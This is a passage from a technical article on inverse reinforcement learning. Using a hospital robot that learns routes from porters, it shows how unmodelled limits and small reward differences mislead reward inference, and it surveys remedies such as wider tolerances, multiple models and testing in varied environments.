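With $\beta=1$ and no cost limit, a porter takes the short corridor on 50.25 per cent of trips if it is worth 0.01 to him, and on 49.75 per cent if it is worth −0.01. It takes more than 100,000 trips to tell with 95 per cent confidence whether his rate is above or below 50 per cent. A mistake lowers the robot's reward by only 0.01 per trip. But a robot that wrongly concludes that the short corridor is better, and plans without a limit, always takes it and exceeds the hospital's limit of 0.3 by 0.7.

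Requiring rewards to have a minimum length doesn't help, because shaping can add length. For example, rewards of 10.01 and 10 for the two routes form a long vector, even though they differ by only 0.01. Requiring a minimum length after canonicalising would exclude such pairs, but it would also exclude the porter whose limit makes him exactly indifferent, which is the case behind Lindner and colleagues' Proposition 1.

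### Limits the robot doesn't know about

An unmodelled limit misleads the robot in a predictable direction. Let the short corridor be worth 1 to a porter with an entropy bonus of weight 1, and let the robot know the weight but not that there is a limit:

| Porter | Share of short trips | Inferred value of short corridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has no limit | 73% | 1.00 |
| Obeys a limit of 0.3 | 30% | −0.85 |
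| Has a limit of 0.3 but often breaks it | 40% | −0.41 |

The robot attributes the porter's obedience to dislike, so it undervalues whatever the limit restricts. On the first task this error is safe, because the robot always goes the long way. If it also has the limit, it counts the harm twice and gives up 0.3 in task reward for no benefit. But if the next task is urgent, which adds 1 to the value of a short trip, the robot values the short corridor at 0.15 and, without a limit of its own, takes it every time. The porter would still have taken it only 30 per cent of the time.

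Breaking the limit has the opposite effect. Each extra trip through the ward leads the robot to infer that the short corridor is better or the harm smaller. With Kim and colleagues' method, the robot would adopt this porter's 0.4 as its own limit. If people take the long way only when a supervisor is present, a robot that learns from them may never see how often they break the rule, or may see little else, depending on who made the recordings.

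More data concentrates the robot's posterior on the wrong reward. After 100 trips by the obedient porter, the data are about $3\times10^{17}$ times as likely under a value of −0.85 as under the true value of 1, so no sample from the posterior will be near the true value. The value at risk of always going the long way will be zero, although the robot's true regret against the best safe policy is 0.3. A consistent reward set with a small tolerance also excludes the true reward, as does a credible set if none of its theories includes the limit.

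A robot can be wrong about which options a person had. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied such errors in 2020 and, as Skalse and Abate report, showed that some are catastrophic.

### Wider tolerances and several models

One response is to widen the tolerance $t$ of the consistent reward set. If $t$ is at least the return the demonstrator gives up, the set contains the true reward, and Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case bound holds without any model of the demonstrator's mistakes.

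For the obedient porter, $t$ must be at least 0.7, because he earns 0.3 per trip, not counting the entropy bonus, and would earn 1 by always going short. That is large enough that, if the short corridor can be worth anything between −1 and 1, every possible value fits his behaviour. The best the robot can do is toss a coin on each trip, which gives a worst-case regret of 0.5, the same as if it had never seen him.

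Knowing the limit helps far more than a wide tolerance. Even with no information about the reward, a robot that must keep $p$ at or below 0.3 can choose $p=0.15$ and lose at most 0.15 against the best safe policy. If it also compares the porter's policy only with other safe policies, $t=0$ is enough. The short corridor must then be worth at least 0, and taking it on 30 per cent of trips is optimal for every such value.

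Another reply is to consider several models at once, such as one in which the porter dislikes the ward and one in which he obeys a limit. As with the two theories about the ward in the last section, a credible set with a low enough threshold keeps both, but watching the porter for longer doesn't show which is true.

This approach cannot include every conceivable model. A porter who perfectly maximises one reward behaves exactly like one who perfectly minimises its negative. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out such degenerate answers when a machine learns the reward and the model together from one set of behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) therefore collects behaviour on tasks whose rewards are already known and uses it to learn the mapping from behaviour to reward directly. A hospital could observe porters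 on deliveries with a known bonus, but the accuracy of the learned mapping would be limited by how closely those deliveries match the robot's task.

### Checks on new behaviour

The robot can also test whether its model predicts demonstrations it did not learn from. On ordinary trips this test is almost useless, because the model without a limit correctly predicts that the obedient porter will go short on 30 per cent of new trips. Hoeffding's inequality can use such a match to bound the prediction error, but by Theorem 3, a small error does not prove that the reward is right.

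The test works better when conditions change between demonstrations. If urgency adds 1 to the value of a short trip, the model without a limit predicts that 54 per cent of the porter's trips will be short, while a porter at his limit will stay at 30 per cent. Thirty urgent trips would usually be enough to distinguish the two. A designer should therefore reserve for testing the demonstrations that differ most from the rest, especially those in which a suspected rule and a suspected preference would lead to different choices.

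Data from varied environments serve the same purpose during learning, and proofs support their use. Villin and colleagues cite earlier results showing that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity left by demonstrations in only one. Their own method (November 2026) first cycles through the available environments until its estimate is reliable, then requests demonstrations wherever they should be most informative. In experiments, it learned a reward that transferred equally well from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations other methods needed. The regret bound also extends to environments outside the available set, with an added error that more data may not remove.

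These guarantees are consistent with Skalse and Abate's results because Villin and colleagues assume bounded rewards that are linear in known features, which excludes the extreme rewards in the examples above. They also bound the loss of return rather than a normalised distance, so confusing 0.01 with −0.01 makes little difference.

Their bound still includes the error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality. The obedient porter falls short of the best policy by 0.40 per trip, including the entropy bonus, because the robot compares him with a porter who has no limit. More demonstrations from him don't remove that part of the error, no matter how many hospitals they come from, if the same unmodelled limit applies in each.
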